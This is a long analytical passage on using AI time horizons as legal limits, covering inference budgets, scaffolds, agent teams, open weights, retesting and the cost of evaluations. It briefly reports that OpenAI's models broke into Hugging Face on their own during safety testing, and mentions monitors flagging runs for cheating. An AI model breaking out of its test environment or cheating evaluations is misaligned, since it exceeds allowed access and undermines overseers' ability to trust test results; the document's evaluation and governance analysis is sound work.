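The second reply used METR's data. The discussion under Greenblatt's post links to a fuller analysis on the same Redwood Research blog, *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*. The analysis takes the tasks near each model's 50% horizon that the model solved, and divides the cost of the successful runs by what a person would have cost. For current frontier models the typical ratio was about 3%, and it had not risen as horizons lengthened.

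The analysis then caps spending on each task at a fraction of its human cost, which is the rule B(t) = w × t with a smaller w. It estimates the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of solving within the cap. Since 2024 that length has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether with a cap of a quarter of the human cost, a cap of a thirty-second ($3.75 an hour for a human cost of $120 an hour), or no cap.

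The disagreement with Ord is largely about method. In the analysis, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but Ord's approach needs a budget of more than $10 per attempt to reach a horizon in that range. This is because the 50% horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, so expensive successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours raise it. Dividing the budget those successes require by a much shorter horizon gives an hourly cost that Redwood Research found to be 9 to 64 times too high, depending on the model.

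This is a strong objection to Ord's hourly costs as a guide to what users pay, since a run that succeeds for $1.29 doesn't use up its full allowance. But the low figure counts only successful runs, and models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length. The analysis also had to estimate prices from total token counts, assuming an equal split between input and output. Including failed runs raised the ratio for OpenAI's early reasoning models but changed it little for most others. A user who has to pay for failures can estimate the price of a success as the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success, a formula METR takes from Erol and colleagues (2025). At 50% reliability this doubles the cost, so a ratio of 3% becomes about 6%.

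Ord's method is more relevant to a legal test, because a legal budget is a cap and someone has to set its level. In Redwood's own reconstruction, GPT-5's horizon was about two hours with a cap of $10 per task and rose towards three and a half hours with larger caps. A tester who chose the $10 cap because it seemed generous next to the median cost of $1.29 would have missed more than an hour of the horizon. A cap proportional to each task's human cost handles this better than one cap for all tasks, because it allows more money for the long tasks that need it.

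In a discussion of his post, Greenblatt pointed out, and Ord agreed, that METR's chart does not show the best result a user could get for each price, because it counts runs that are unfinished at a given budget as failures. An agent given the smaller budget from the start might have worked differently. This may partly explain why, on Ord's reading, some models' horizons grew as fast as the fifth power of the compute at small budgets. A legal test can avoid this problem by giving the model the real budget, telling it how much it has, and not inferring its performance from runs that had more.

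Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a response to Ord, accepts that new abilities can be expensive at first but finds that the cost of reaching a given level falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at about a third of the cost. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found about the same annual rate using a larger set of benchmark prices.

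Even on Ord's figures, a horizon that is too expensive to use doesn't stay that way for long. At $350 an hour, o3 cost about three times as much as a person. If the cost of that level of ability fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, some model would match the human price within six to eight months. Epoch AI cautions that the trend may slow and that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle, so benchmark prices may understate what the same ability costs in practice. But a statute has to work for years, and a limit that ignored a horizon because of its expense would be out of date before most court cases ended.

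### Dollars or tokens in a statute

One reason to write a legal budget in dollars is that dollars cover more of what a system uses. A token limit in the NanoGPT trial would not have limited the 70–90% of spending that went on experiments. Tokens are also a poor common unit for different models. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. A token cap that suited one of them would be far too tight or too loose for the other, while a dollar cap at least reflects what each costs to use.

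The drawback of a dollar budget is that the seller sets the price. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast AI agents operate a computer, notes that its reported costs hold only for the time of testing because the companies hosting the models control later changes. Prices also vary by mode. Fast mode for Opus 4.6 cost six times the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, and for Fable 5.2 it costs twice the standard price. A fixed dollar budget would buy half as many tokens at Fable's fast price as at its standard price, and at AISI's exchange rate the measured horizon would shrink by about 36%, although the model and the quality of its work would be the same. At six times the standard price, the horizon would shrink by more than two-thirds. A company with a model near the limit would want it tested at the highest price,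 so the law would have to require testing at the lowest price available to customers.

Specifying a price is harder when the model has no single seller. Anyone can host a model whose weights are public, at whatever price their hardware allows. A developer that uses its own model internally pays only for the computation, which may cost much less than the list price. A dollar test at list prices would then understate what the developer can do with the model.

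Prices matter more under the rule B(t) = w × t than under a fixed budget, because longer tasks bring larger budgets, and these put still longer tasks within reach. The system's horizon T is the task length at which the allowed money is just enough:

T = h(w × T)

If the horizon T grows as the power e of the budget, T is proportional to w^(e/(1 − e)). Halving token prices has the same effect as doubling w. With AISI's elasticity of e = 0.65, halving prices would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, compared with 1.57 under a fixed dollar budget. With the 0.31 from Ord's GPT-5 figures, it would multiply the horizon by about 1.4. As e approaches 1, the formula gives no stable answer, which is the case METR warns about.

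The larger of these multipliers probably overstates the problem. AISI measured its elasticity only up to 50 million tokens, which at the price estimated above for Fable 5.2 is about 2% of what a person would cost for a 14-hour task. The curve may well flatten between that budget and the full human cost. If it does, neither prices nor wages matter much, and the money rule gives the same horizon as METR's plateau rule. Redwood's caps suggest that this already holds for METR's software tasks. Nobody will know whether it holds for cyber tasks until someone tests them with budgets that match the human cost. Until then, a legislature that adopted the money rule for cyber tasks would be choosing a number without knowing how much it affects the result.

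A dollar budget also buys more tokens as prices fall, even if the legislature never changes the figure. Fable 5.2, for example, costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year while its computing capacity had grown 2.6 times, so each unit of computing capacity supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work. If the cost of running an unchanged model halved, the same budget would buy twice as many tokens, and at AISI's rate the model's measured horizon would rise from three hours to 4.7. The model would comply with a four-hour limit one year and exceed it the next. The longer horizon would fairly reflect what users could do with it, but its developer could not know in advance when the model would become illegal.

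Dollars are more useful for setting the size of a test budget than for defining the test itself. A regulator could start from the cost of paying a person to do a task at the legal threshold, convert it into tokens and processor-hours at the model's lowest current price, and write those numbers into the test conditions for that model. The regulator would have to date the conversion and repeat it as prices fell.

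Human cost is also a sensible ceiling on the budget only when the concern is ordinary commercial use. A firm has little reason to pay more for an AI system's work than for an engineer's. But someone planning a secret cyberattack might pay ten times the human price, because hiring skilled people means finding them, trusting them and keeping them quiet.

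## How a system that passed its test can cross the line later

Suppose a law bans AI systems with a time horizon above some limit, and a regulator certifies a model because it tested below that limit. Even if the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, stay the same for years, its horizon can rise because users choose the budget, the scaffold and the number of runs. In the example below, a model that tests at a quarter of the legal limit exceeds the limit when a user spends about $19 on a task.

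### What can change while the weights stay the same

The simplest way for a system to cross the line after passing its test is to get a larger token budget. The tester's token cap is a setting in the scaffold, and a user who runs a different scaffold can set it higher. A larger budget raised the time horizon of the frontier models AISI tested from about 2 hours to about 14.

As tokens get cheaper, more people can afford the larger budget. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Other ways of averaging the same data gave 27 and 32,000, so the estimate is very uncertain. It also tracks the cheapest model at each date, and a new model would need its own certificate. The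 cost of running one unchanged model falls only as fast as hardware and hosting software improve.

Better compaction can let a model use a token budget that it could not use before. In the earlier illustration, 200 turns filled a record of 200,000 tokens and required the model to read about 20 million. The smallest context window among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested was 200,000 tokens. Without compaction, a model with that window would have to stop after those 200 turns, and a tester would find a plateau at about 20 million tokens. With compaction, the run can continue and the plateau may disappear.

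Other parts of the scaffold can have the same effect. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. When the model made separate attempts and kept the best, it passed 80% of the tasks with a budget of 1,000 tokens and 78% with 5,000, which looks like a plateau. When it worked in a loop with feedback, its pass rate rose from 58% to 93% over the same range and was close to 100% at 20,000 tokens. The sample is small and the budgets are tiny by current standards, but a regulator who had certified the model based on the separate attempts would have underestimated what it could do with 5,000 tokens.

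More runs can help after a single long run has slowed down. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated their solutions on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The best of ten independent attempts by the same system at the same budget beats one more such attempt ten times out of eleven, so repeated attempts gain exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Several systems working in one session gained more than this at small budgets, but with all benchmarks pooled, every system gained less at the largest budgets. At those budgets, a user would have done better to start again and keep the best result.

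Users can also combine models into teams. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had a lead agent hand out work to others on 200 tasks. Each task was to rebuild a program from its documentation and from watching it run. Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol did better than one Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much. A Sol lead with 16 copies of the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna scored within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost, as long as the Luna copies only explored the program and planned. Using more than four agents to write or check code brought no further improvement.

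The cheap team gained a modest 7.1% over a single Sol agent, and teams generally gained more on easy tasks than on hard ones. Teams may therefore raise success rates more than they lengthen horizons. They still create a problem for a certificate, because a regulator might have tested Sol and Luna separately but never together.

### MirrorCode: weeks of work in one run

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI and METR launched in June 2026, shows how much of a system's ability a normal spending cap can hide. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), many software benchmarks allow around $1 to $10 per task. MirrorCode allowed up to a billion tokens per run in its original tests, and more for the largest programs. A billion tokens is 400 times AISI's smaller budget.

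The model has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code. It can run the original and read the documentation. Its version must produce exactly the same output on hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of these so that the model can't pass by storing a table of answers. The scaffold is a simple ReAct loop with compaction, and the model can check its code against the visible tests any number of times.

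The main example in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI help 2 to 17 weeks, or $12,000 to $102,000 at $150 an hour. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so gotree doesn't strictly count as solved. A tester with a $10 cap would have stopped the run about 4% of the way through and recorded a clear failure.

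AISI notes that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode to make progress that earlier models could not. Even with large budgets, the best solve rate was 56%, by Opus 4.7. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the researchers' finding that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run scoring over 99%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model solved any program in the largest size group. The 19-day run cost $2,600.

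These results don't translate directly into a time horizon. The models may have seen the original code in training, although they rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did. A reader commenting on the launch note argued that most of the programs are collections of standard functions, which a model can write one at a time. If so, "weeks of work" overstates the difficulty, because a string of short tasks doesn't count as a long one. Epoch AI replies that the model has to devise a structure for the whole program. The task also comes with a much more exact specification than most week-long jobs. MirrorCode is good evidence that a capped test can miss a lot, but weaker evidence that what it misses amounts to weeks of work.

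### The Erdős unit-distance problem

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the unit-distance problem. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number grew only slightly faster than n. The model proved that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the model's proof.

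OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of inference compute. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, the resulting chart shows that the internal model succeeded only half the time even with the largest token budget. At that rate, making five runs instead of one would raise the chance of finding the proof at least once from 50% to about 97%. The simple formula for repeated runs is reliable here because all the runs are on the same problem.

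OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and it drew the curve for one that it already knew the model could solve. A regulator therefore can't use the curve to estimate how often large budgets succeed on open problems in general. The result also gives no time horizon, because nobody can say how long a human would need for a problem that stood for nearly 80 years.

Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5, a model that was already publicly available, could also disprove the conjecture when given a small hint. The model had not changed, but people now knew what to tell it. A test done before the announcement would not have included that hint, and a regulator can't try every prompt that users will later think of.

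### A legal line at eight hours

A simple formula shows how far a certified model may be from the limit. If the horizon grows as the power e of the token budget, where e is the elasticity, the budget at which the model reaches the legal line is

B* = B₀ × (H/h₀)^(1/e)

Here h₀ is the horizon measured at the test budget B₀, and H is the legal line. Suppose H is 8 hours and a system has a measured horizon of 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens. Its horizon has to grow fourfold to reach the line. With an elasticity of 0.65, the figure derived earlier from AISI's cyber tests, that takes about 8.4 times as many tokens (4^(1/0.65)).

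| How the horizon responds to the budget | Tokens per task at which the system crosses 8 hours | Approximate cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 0.9 | 12 million | $11 |
| Elasticity 0.65 | 21 million | $19 |
| Elasticity 0.3 | 254 million | $234 |
| Elasticity 0.65 up to 10 million tokens, then a plateau | Never in a single run, since the horizon stops at 4.9 hours | – |

The costs assume the price estimated earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, about $46 for 50 million tokens. A person working eight hours at $150 an hour would cost $1,200, so even with an elasticity of 0.3 the system crosses the line at a fifth of the human price, without tokens getting cheaper.

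The crossing point depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody knows precisely. The rounding in AISI's published horizons alone allows values from 0.54 to 0.77, which put the crossing between 15 and 33 million tokens. The low figure of 0.3 is close to what Ord's numbers implied for GPT-5 on software tasks. A system could therefore cross the same legal line at 5 times the test budget in one field and at 100 times in another.

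Repeated attempts can extend a system's horizon even after it has stopped growing with a larger token budget. If the law measures horizons at 50% reliability, and the model's runs vary as GPT-5's did, then keeping the best of five runs multiplies the horizon by about 2.2, provided there is a reliable way to tell which run succeeded. The system in the last row would then reach nearly 11 hours with five runs of 10 million tokens each, for about $46, although no single run could get it past five hours.

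### Whether any system can cross any line

A law that limits horizons only needs to deal with budgets that somebody might actually use. With unlimited compute, the limit would be meaningless. A language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with endless runs and a perfect checker it would eventually produce the answer to any problem that has a checkable answer. But the number of runs needed could be far more than people could ever pay for.

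The formula gives very different answers for such budgets depending on the elasticity. If the line is at 2,000 hours, about a year of a person's work, getting there from 2 hours takes about 100 billion tokens at an elasticity of 0.65. Those tokens would cost roughly $95,000, a third of what the person would cost. At an elasticity of 0.3, the cost would be $23 billion. So the objection is strong if curves stay steep and very weak if they flatten.

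Most of the evidence shows diminishing returns, but where the gains stop is less clear. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by release date and found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period. Models trained with more compute also scored higher at any inference budget. On GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the larger ones reached with 111,000. The useful budget generally grew over time, however, so a plateau measured on one generation doesn't carry over to the next. These results are averages over different models, mostly on tests much shorter than a day's work, so they are weak evidence of what one agent would do with a billion tokens.

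*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) gives a more direct example, from January. A much larger token budget barely improved one anonymised model's success rate on the Cybench hacking tasks, even though the model had reached its token limit in about 81% of its failures. By contrast, the agents in *When Agents Slow Down* were still improving at 100 million tokens, though more slowly.

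The results suggest that many systems could not cross a line far above their measured horizon at any price someone would pay. They are much less reassuring when the line is only a few times the measured horizon, as in the eight-hour example. In that case, a regulator would need some protection against what users do after the test.

### Certifying with a margin

The regulator could allow for larger budgets by requiring the tested horizon to fall well below the legal line. If users might spend up to B_max, the highest horizon that should pass is

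H / (B_max/B₀)^e

If the line is 8 hours, the test allows 2.5 million tokens and users use 50 million, a system with an elasticity of 0.65 stays under the line only if its tested horizon is at most about 68 minutes. With an elasticity of 0.3, the limit is 3 hours 15 minutes. The 2-hour system from the example would therefore cross the line if the elasticity were 0.65, but not if it were 0.3.

If the margin has to cover MirrorCode's billion tokens, the highest passing horizon at 0.65 drops to about ten minutes. METR estimated that GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of 26 minutes at 80% reliability on its software tasks, so such a margin would probably exclude almost every recent model, including those whose curves flatten early. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, so a margin that suits today's models would be too small for later ones. A margin works better when the test budget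 is already large, because it then has to cover only the gain from tokens beyond that budget.

### A certificate with a token limit

A certificate could instead be valid only up to a stated budget. The regulator might approve the example system for up to 20 million tokens per task, where its expected horizon is 7.7 hours, and require the company that hosts the model to stop runs at that limit. The host already counts every token for billing. The advantage over a margin is that the model stays available for the great majority of uses.

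The limit is hard to enforce because a host sees requests, not tasks. A user who reaches the limit can ask for a summary and paste it into a new session, which is context compaction done by hand. In the teams that Samway and colleagues tested, each worker had its own context and saw only its own subtask, so a host that counted tokens per conversation would count one large job as 17 small ones. Counting per customer would catch this, but a firm with a thousand programmers can use 20 million tokens within minutes on ordinary work. Users can also spread a job over several hosts, and a developer using its own model internally would have to enforce the limit against itself.

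In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord points out that limits on training compute regulate dangerous objects, whereas a limit that also counts inference depends on how somebody uses the model. He calls this "a different and more challenging kind of governance threshold". A token-limited certificate is a rule of that kind, so it requires monitoring customers as well as testing the model. The limit would also forbid legitimate long projects such as rebuilding gotree.

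### Retesting and forecasting

Regulators could test again when budgets or prices change, which some laws and company policies already require in certain cases. At an elasticity of 0.65, the example system's horizon rises from 2 hours to 3.1, 4.9, 7.7 and then 12.1 hours as the typical budget repeatedly doubles. A regulator who retested at every doubling could act after the third retest, when the horizon was 7.7 hours and still below the line. If the regulator instead waited for a tenfold increase, the horizon would already be 8.9 hours, over the line, by the first retest.

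Each retest costs money. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) puts a single run of AISI's simulated-network test at roughly $3,000 to $5,000 per frontier model, and one run is far too few to estimate a success rate. Somebody also has to notice the change that triggers a retest. Price lists are public, but a better scaffold may come from an outside programmer unknown to the developer, or a company with no reason to report it may keep it private. By the time a model fails a retest, customers may have built their businesses on it, so the regulator will be under pressure to find that it passed.

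Testers could get earlier warning by measuring horizons at several small budgets, fitting a capability curve and estimating where it will cross the line. AISI is developing methods for this but still lists it as an open question whether low-budget runs can predict high-budget ones.

Runs with small token budgets are weak evidence of how fast the horizon grows at larger budgets. Between 1.25 and 2.5 million tokens, the horizon would grow by 23% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 87% at 0.9. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5, 117 to 480 minutes, is far wider than the difference between those two cases. Using the same tasks at both budgets would narrow the interval, but perhaps not enough to tell the two elasticities apart, even though the horizon would cross the line at 254 million tokens with the lower one and at 12 million with the higher. Replaying finished runs at smaller budgets doesn't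 solve this. *Beyond Success Rate* warns against reading the near-zero gain of DeepSeek v4 Pro on Cybench as a sign that the model can't use more tokens, because the original runs had a low token cap, with little beyond it to replay.

A forecast that extends a straight line fitted to small budgets will overshoot if gains slow, as they did in *When Agents Slow Down*, and undershoot if a better scaffold removes a plateau. Forecasts are probably good enough for deciding when to retest but too uncertain to justify a certificate by themselves.

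### Weights that anyone can download

Retesting and token limits work only if somebody can switch the model off or cut a run short, which is no longer possible once the weights have been published or stolen. The token limit is part of the software that serves the model, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run them with other software, without a cap and without reporting how many tokens they use. A regulator can withdraw the certificate, but the copies will still work. A licence that forbids long runs helps only against users whom the developer can identify and sue.

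Monitoring the hardware is also hard. Forethought's essay points out that developers can spread inference over many locations much more easily than training, so governments can't rely on watching a few very large data centres. A single 21-million-token task also takes very little computation.

The essay also gives a reason to think the danger is smaller. If a model needs a lot of inference compute to perform well, its weights are less valuable because whoever downloads or steals them has to pay for that compute. This is a fair point about large-scale use, but it offers weak protection against use on a few important tasks, as in the essay's own example of somebody scaling up inference enormously for a small number of them. If the example system had open weights and cost about as much to run as Fable 5.2, a thousand tasks past the eight-hour line would cost about $19,000.

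The regulator has only one chance to test a model whose weights will be published, and that is before release. The test budget, or the margin added to it, has to cover what users could afford for as long as they might run the model, and scaffolds that nobody has written yet. A developer who keeps the weights private could get a certificate at 20 million tokens and accept later retests, while a developer who wants to publish a model with the same test results would have to show that its curve flattens below the line.

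## What testing at generous budgets costs

Testing whether a frontier model crosses an eight-hour line would probably cost a few hundred thousand dollars in tokens, which is under 1% of what such a model costs to train. Paying people to do the same tasks can cost more than the tokens, and finding enough calendar time is harder than finding the money. Nobody can currently afford to measure the most a model could do with an unlimited budget.

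### The price of one run

In the March study with Irregular, a run under AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The average was so far below the maximum presumably because many runs ended early, when the model found the flag or gave up. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost under $1 on the easier tasks, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few.

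Those prices are for models released up to November 2025. A current estimate depends on the mix of tokens, because cached text is much cheaper. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) recorded 693 agent runs over a month. Input made up 99% of the tokens, and 94.9% of that input came from the cache. If a run on Claude Fable 5.2 had the same mix, a million tokens would contain about 10,000 output tokens ($0.40), 50,000 fresh input tokens ($0.40) and 940,000 cached ones ($0.19). The total would be about $1, ignoring any fee for storing text in the cache. A full run of 50 million tokens would cost about $50, close to the $46 estimated earlier, and a run of a billion tokens about $1,000.

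The estimated cost depends heavily on the assumed token mix. Without a cache, the 50-million-token run would cost about $416. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark that gives models between $1 and $50 per task, converts dollars to tokens by assuming 90% input and 10% output at list prices. Under that assumption, the same run would cost $560, and a $50 cap would stop it after about 4.5 million tokens. A regulator converting a dollar budget into tokens should therefore first measure the mix in real runs.

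Raising a spending cap usually raises actual spending by less than the increase in the cap. The five models in *APEX-Accounting* used 64.7% of the $50 cap on average, and the cap cut short at most 16.9% of any model's runs. But *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that the most expensive run of a software task generally costs twice as much as the cheapest run of the same task, so a tester needs a reserve.

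### From one run to a suite

METR's enlarged suite has 228 tasks, so running each task six times takes 1,368 runs. The table shows the token bill for that suite and for a hypothetical suite of 30 tasks that each take a person a week.

| Test of one model | Runs | Assumed price per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite at AISI's average price | 1,368 | $10 | About $14,000 |
| METR's suite at AISI's highest price | 1,368 | $60 | About $82,000 |
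| METR's suite, 50 million tokens of Fable 5.2 in every run | 1,368 | $50 | About $68,000 |
| 30 week-long tasks, 1 billion tokens per run | 180 | $1,000 | $180,000 |
| 30 week-long tasks, 5 billion tokens per run | 180 | $5,000 | $900,000 |

The first two rows assume that software tasks cost as much to run as AISI's cyber tasks. All the rows assume list prices, one scaffold, one budget and no rented processors for experiments. The totals for METR's suite are probably too high, because its many very short tasks use few tokens. METR mentions about 1,000 runs per evaluation.

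The last two rows are much higher because, by AISI's estimate, an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and week-long work takes billions. At $1 per million tokens, the hour-long run costs a few dollars and the week-long run costs thousands. The 19-day run on MirrorCode cost $2,600, which falls in that range. A week-long run that uses 5 billion tokens costs $5,000, nearly as much as the $6,000 a person would earn for 40 hours at $150 an hour.

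Testing more than one configuration multiplies these totals. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of testing costs, reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 per run, but running everything eight times to measure reliability would bring the total to about $320,000. The survey also cites a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33 depending on the agent configuration. A law that required tests in several scaffolds, to prevent developers from picking a weak one, would have to allow for these differences in cost.

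### What the token bill leaves out

Human baselines can cost more than the AI runs. If skilled specialists charge $200 to $350 an hour, having three people attempt each of the 30 week-long tasks would take 3,600 hours and cost $720,000 to $1.26 million, at least four times the $180,000 for the model's runs at a billion tokens each. When METR released its existing suite, 26 of the tasks of eight hours or more had only estimated times. Timing three people on each of them would take at least 624 hours, which would cost $125,000 to $218,000 at the same rates.

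The real figure would be higher, because people who fail also need to be paid but give no completion time. But a regulator pays for human times only once and can reuse them for every later model. Somebody also has to build the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points out that the tasks behind METR's original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less. A line at eight hours is therefore at the edge of what they cover.

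Marking adds another expense when there is no program to do it. According to the survey, one attempt by OpenAI's o1 at PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers, used about $400 of tokens. Marking the attempt cost $66 with a small model as the judge and about $830 with o1. Both models are old now, but the example shows that careful marking can cost twice as much as the run.

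Checking for cheating also takes skilled time. METR has several people review each suspicious run, and its monitor flagged 7% of the runs in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation. At that rate, it would flag about 96 runs in a suite of 1,368. If two reviewers spent an hour on each, that would cost about $29,000 at $150 an hour, about twice the $14,000 token bill in the table. Larger budgets make the records longer, so each review takes more time.

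METR's evaluations already take at least one to two weeks, and generous token budgets would make them take longer. If every run in the suite used 50 million tokens, finishing within two weeks would require an average of 3.4 million tokens a minute. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes researchers who share one connection to a model with other testers, quickly hit its usage caps, and sometimes get days instead of weeks to test a model before its release.

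Long runs also need test environments that stay up for days and contain the model. In July, according to Axios, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own during safety testing. The tasks can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

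### Choosing a smaller budget

Irregular proposed using cost per success, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, to judge whether a task is worth attempting. With a very small budget almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI saw this dip on a set of difficult tasks and suggested that testers look for it to avoid overspending.

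The dip in cost per success comes at too small a token budget for a legal limit. In the earlier example, a model's success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. At $1 per million tokens, and assuming that every run uses its whole budget, a success costs $40 at 2 million tokens, about $37 at 3 million and $167 at 50 million. The cost is lowest at around 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds about 8% of the time, so a tester who stopped there would miss most of what the model can do. The dip helps a customer decide how much to spend on each attempt, but a regulator wants to know what happens when somebody spends more.

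AISI's "minimum informative budget" is better suited to a legal test, because it depends on whether a model's reach is still growing. In the analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, a task is within reach if the model solves it in at least two separate runs, so one lucky success is not enough. With five runs per task, a task that the model solves 30% of the time counts as within reach only 47% of the time, and one it solves 10% of the time counts only 8% of the time. A regulator worried about users who make many attempts would need more runs, at least on the hardest tasks.

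Finding the minimum informative budget also costs more than using it. To show that reach has stopped growing at 50 million tokens, the tester has to make runs with more than 50 million. The extra expense is worthwhile only if the same budget can be used for later models, but Ruiloba Portilla found that the largest useful budget grows over time. Comparing budgets that are too small can also wrongly suggest that reach has stopped growing. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* found a nearly flat curve on Cybench from runs with 2.5 million and 5 million tokens, but in AISI's tests models were still solving new tasks above 10 million.

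A tester could also save money by giving large budgets only to tasks near the legal line. Running each of METR's 31 longest tasks six times (186 runs) with a budget of 500 million tokens per run would cost at most $93,000, compared with $684,000 for the whole suite. The tester should then calculate the success rate near the line directly from those runs, because a curve fitted to tasks with different budgets doesn't describe the model at any one budget.

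Testing at generous budgets widens the margin of error. If a model always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third, as GPT-5 did, a true success rate of 50% could be measured as anywhere from about 35% to 65%. More runs of the same tasks would hardly narrow that range, since most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite. The money would be better spent on building more tasks near the legal threshold.

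Other savings carry less risk. Using only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved cuts the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 with little change to the ranking of models. But a legal limit depends on a model's absolute time horizon, which tasks chosen to preserve a ranking may not measure accurately. Telling the agent how much of its budget remains seems safer. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, this cut the number of runs that hit the cap from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16, and the energy used per solved task fell by about 40%.

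### Forecasting from cheap runs

A tester might instead use a small budget and estimate what a larger one would have shown. Researchers have mostly tried this for the number of attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticised the usual method, which fits a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic scales and goes wrong when the sample is too small to show the long-run pattern. They assumed instead that the chances of success on different tasks follow a beta distribution, which has two parameters and covers values between 0 and 1. They also made more attempts at the hardest problems, because a model will almost certainly solve a task within hundreds of attempts whether its chance per attempt is 25% or 75%. Their forecasts were much closer than those from the usual method to the results of 10,000 attempts per problem.

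A result published in September 2026 was less encouraging. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that with n runs per task a tester can measure pass@k directly up to k = n, but that beyond n the results are generally compatible with a range of answers, however many tasks the suite has. This is because a few runs usually miss rare successes. A model with a 1-in-500 chance of solving a task on each run will fail all of 16 runs about 97% of the time, so its results will usually look the same as those for an impossible task. Over 1,000 runs, it would have an 86% chance of solving the task at least once.

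Singh and Singh then measured the ambiguity on the public data from *Large Language Monkeys*. With 16 runs per task, the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 runs was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 in the worst. In one case, on mathematics word problems, a beta-distribution forecast understated the unsolved share by a factor of at least 85.

That error matters little for a time horizon. Only about 0.2% of the problems in that set would remain unsolved after 1,000 runs, so a forecast of practically none would not change the conclusion about whether the model solves half the tasks. A much smaller relative error can matter more in a hard field. If the unsolved share might be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a factor of 1.5, the tester can't tell whether the model solves half the tasks.

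METR's six runs per task are enough for a rule about the best of five runs. The standard estimate scores a task 0 if no run succeeded, 5/6 if one did and 1 if two or more did, then averages the scores. The same data give a much less precise estimate for 24 runs. Singh and Singh show that if a share q of tasks is unsolved after n runs, the share unsolved after k runs is between q^(k/n) and q. If a third of the tasks fail all six runs, the share unsolved after 24 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 33%, even before sampling error. The full success counts would narrow this range, but a regulator who cares about 24 attempts would do better to run all 24.

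Forecasts across token budgets have the same weakness, because a curve can bend beyond the last budget tested, as the curves in *When Agents Slow Down* did.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) describes a way to save money without guessing the shape of the curve. The tester picks each run's cut-off at random, with odds set to keep the average extra cost within a set amount. Because the odds are known, the tester can correct for runs stopped early and calculate an upper bound on how long the agent needs.

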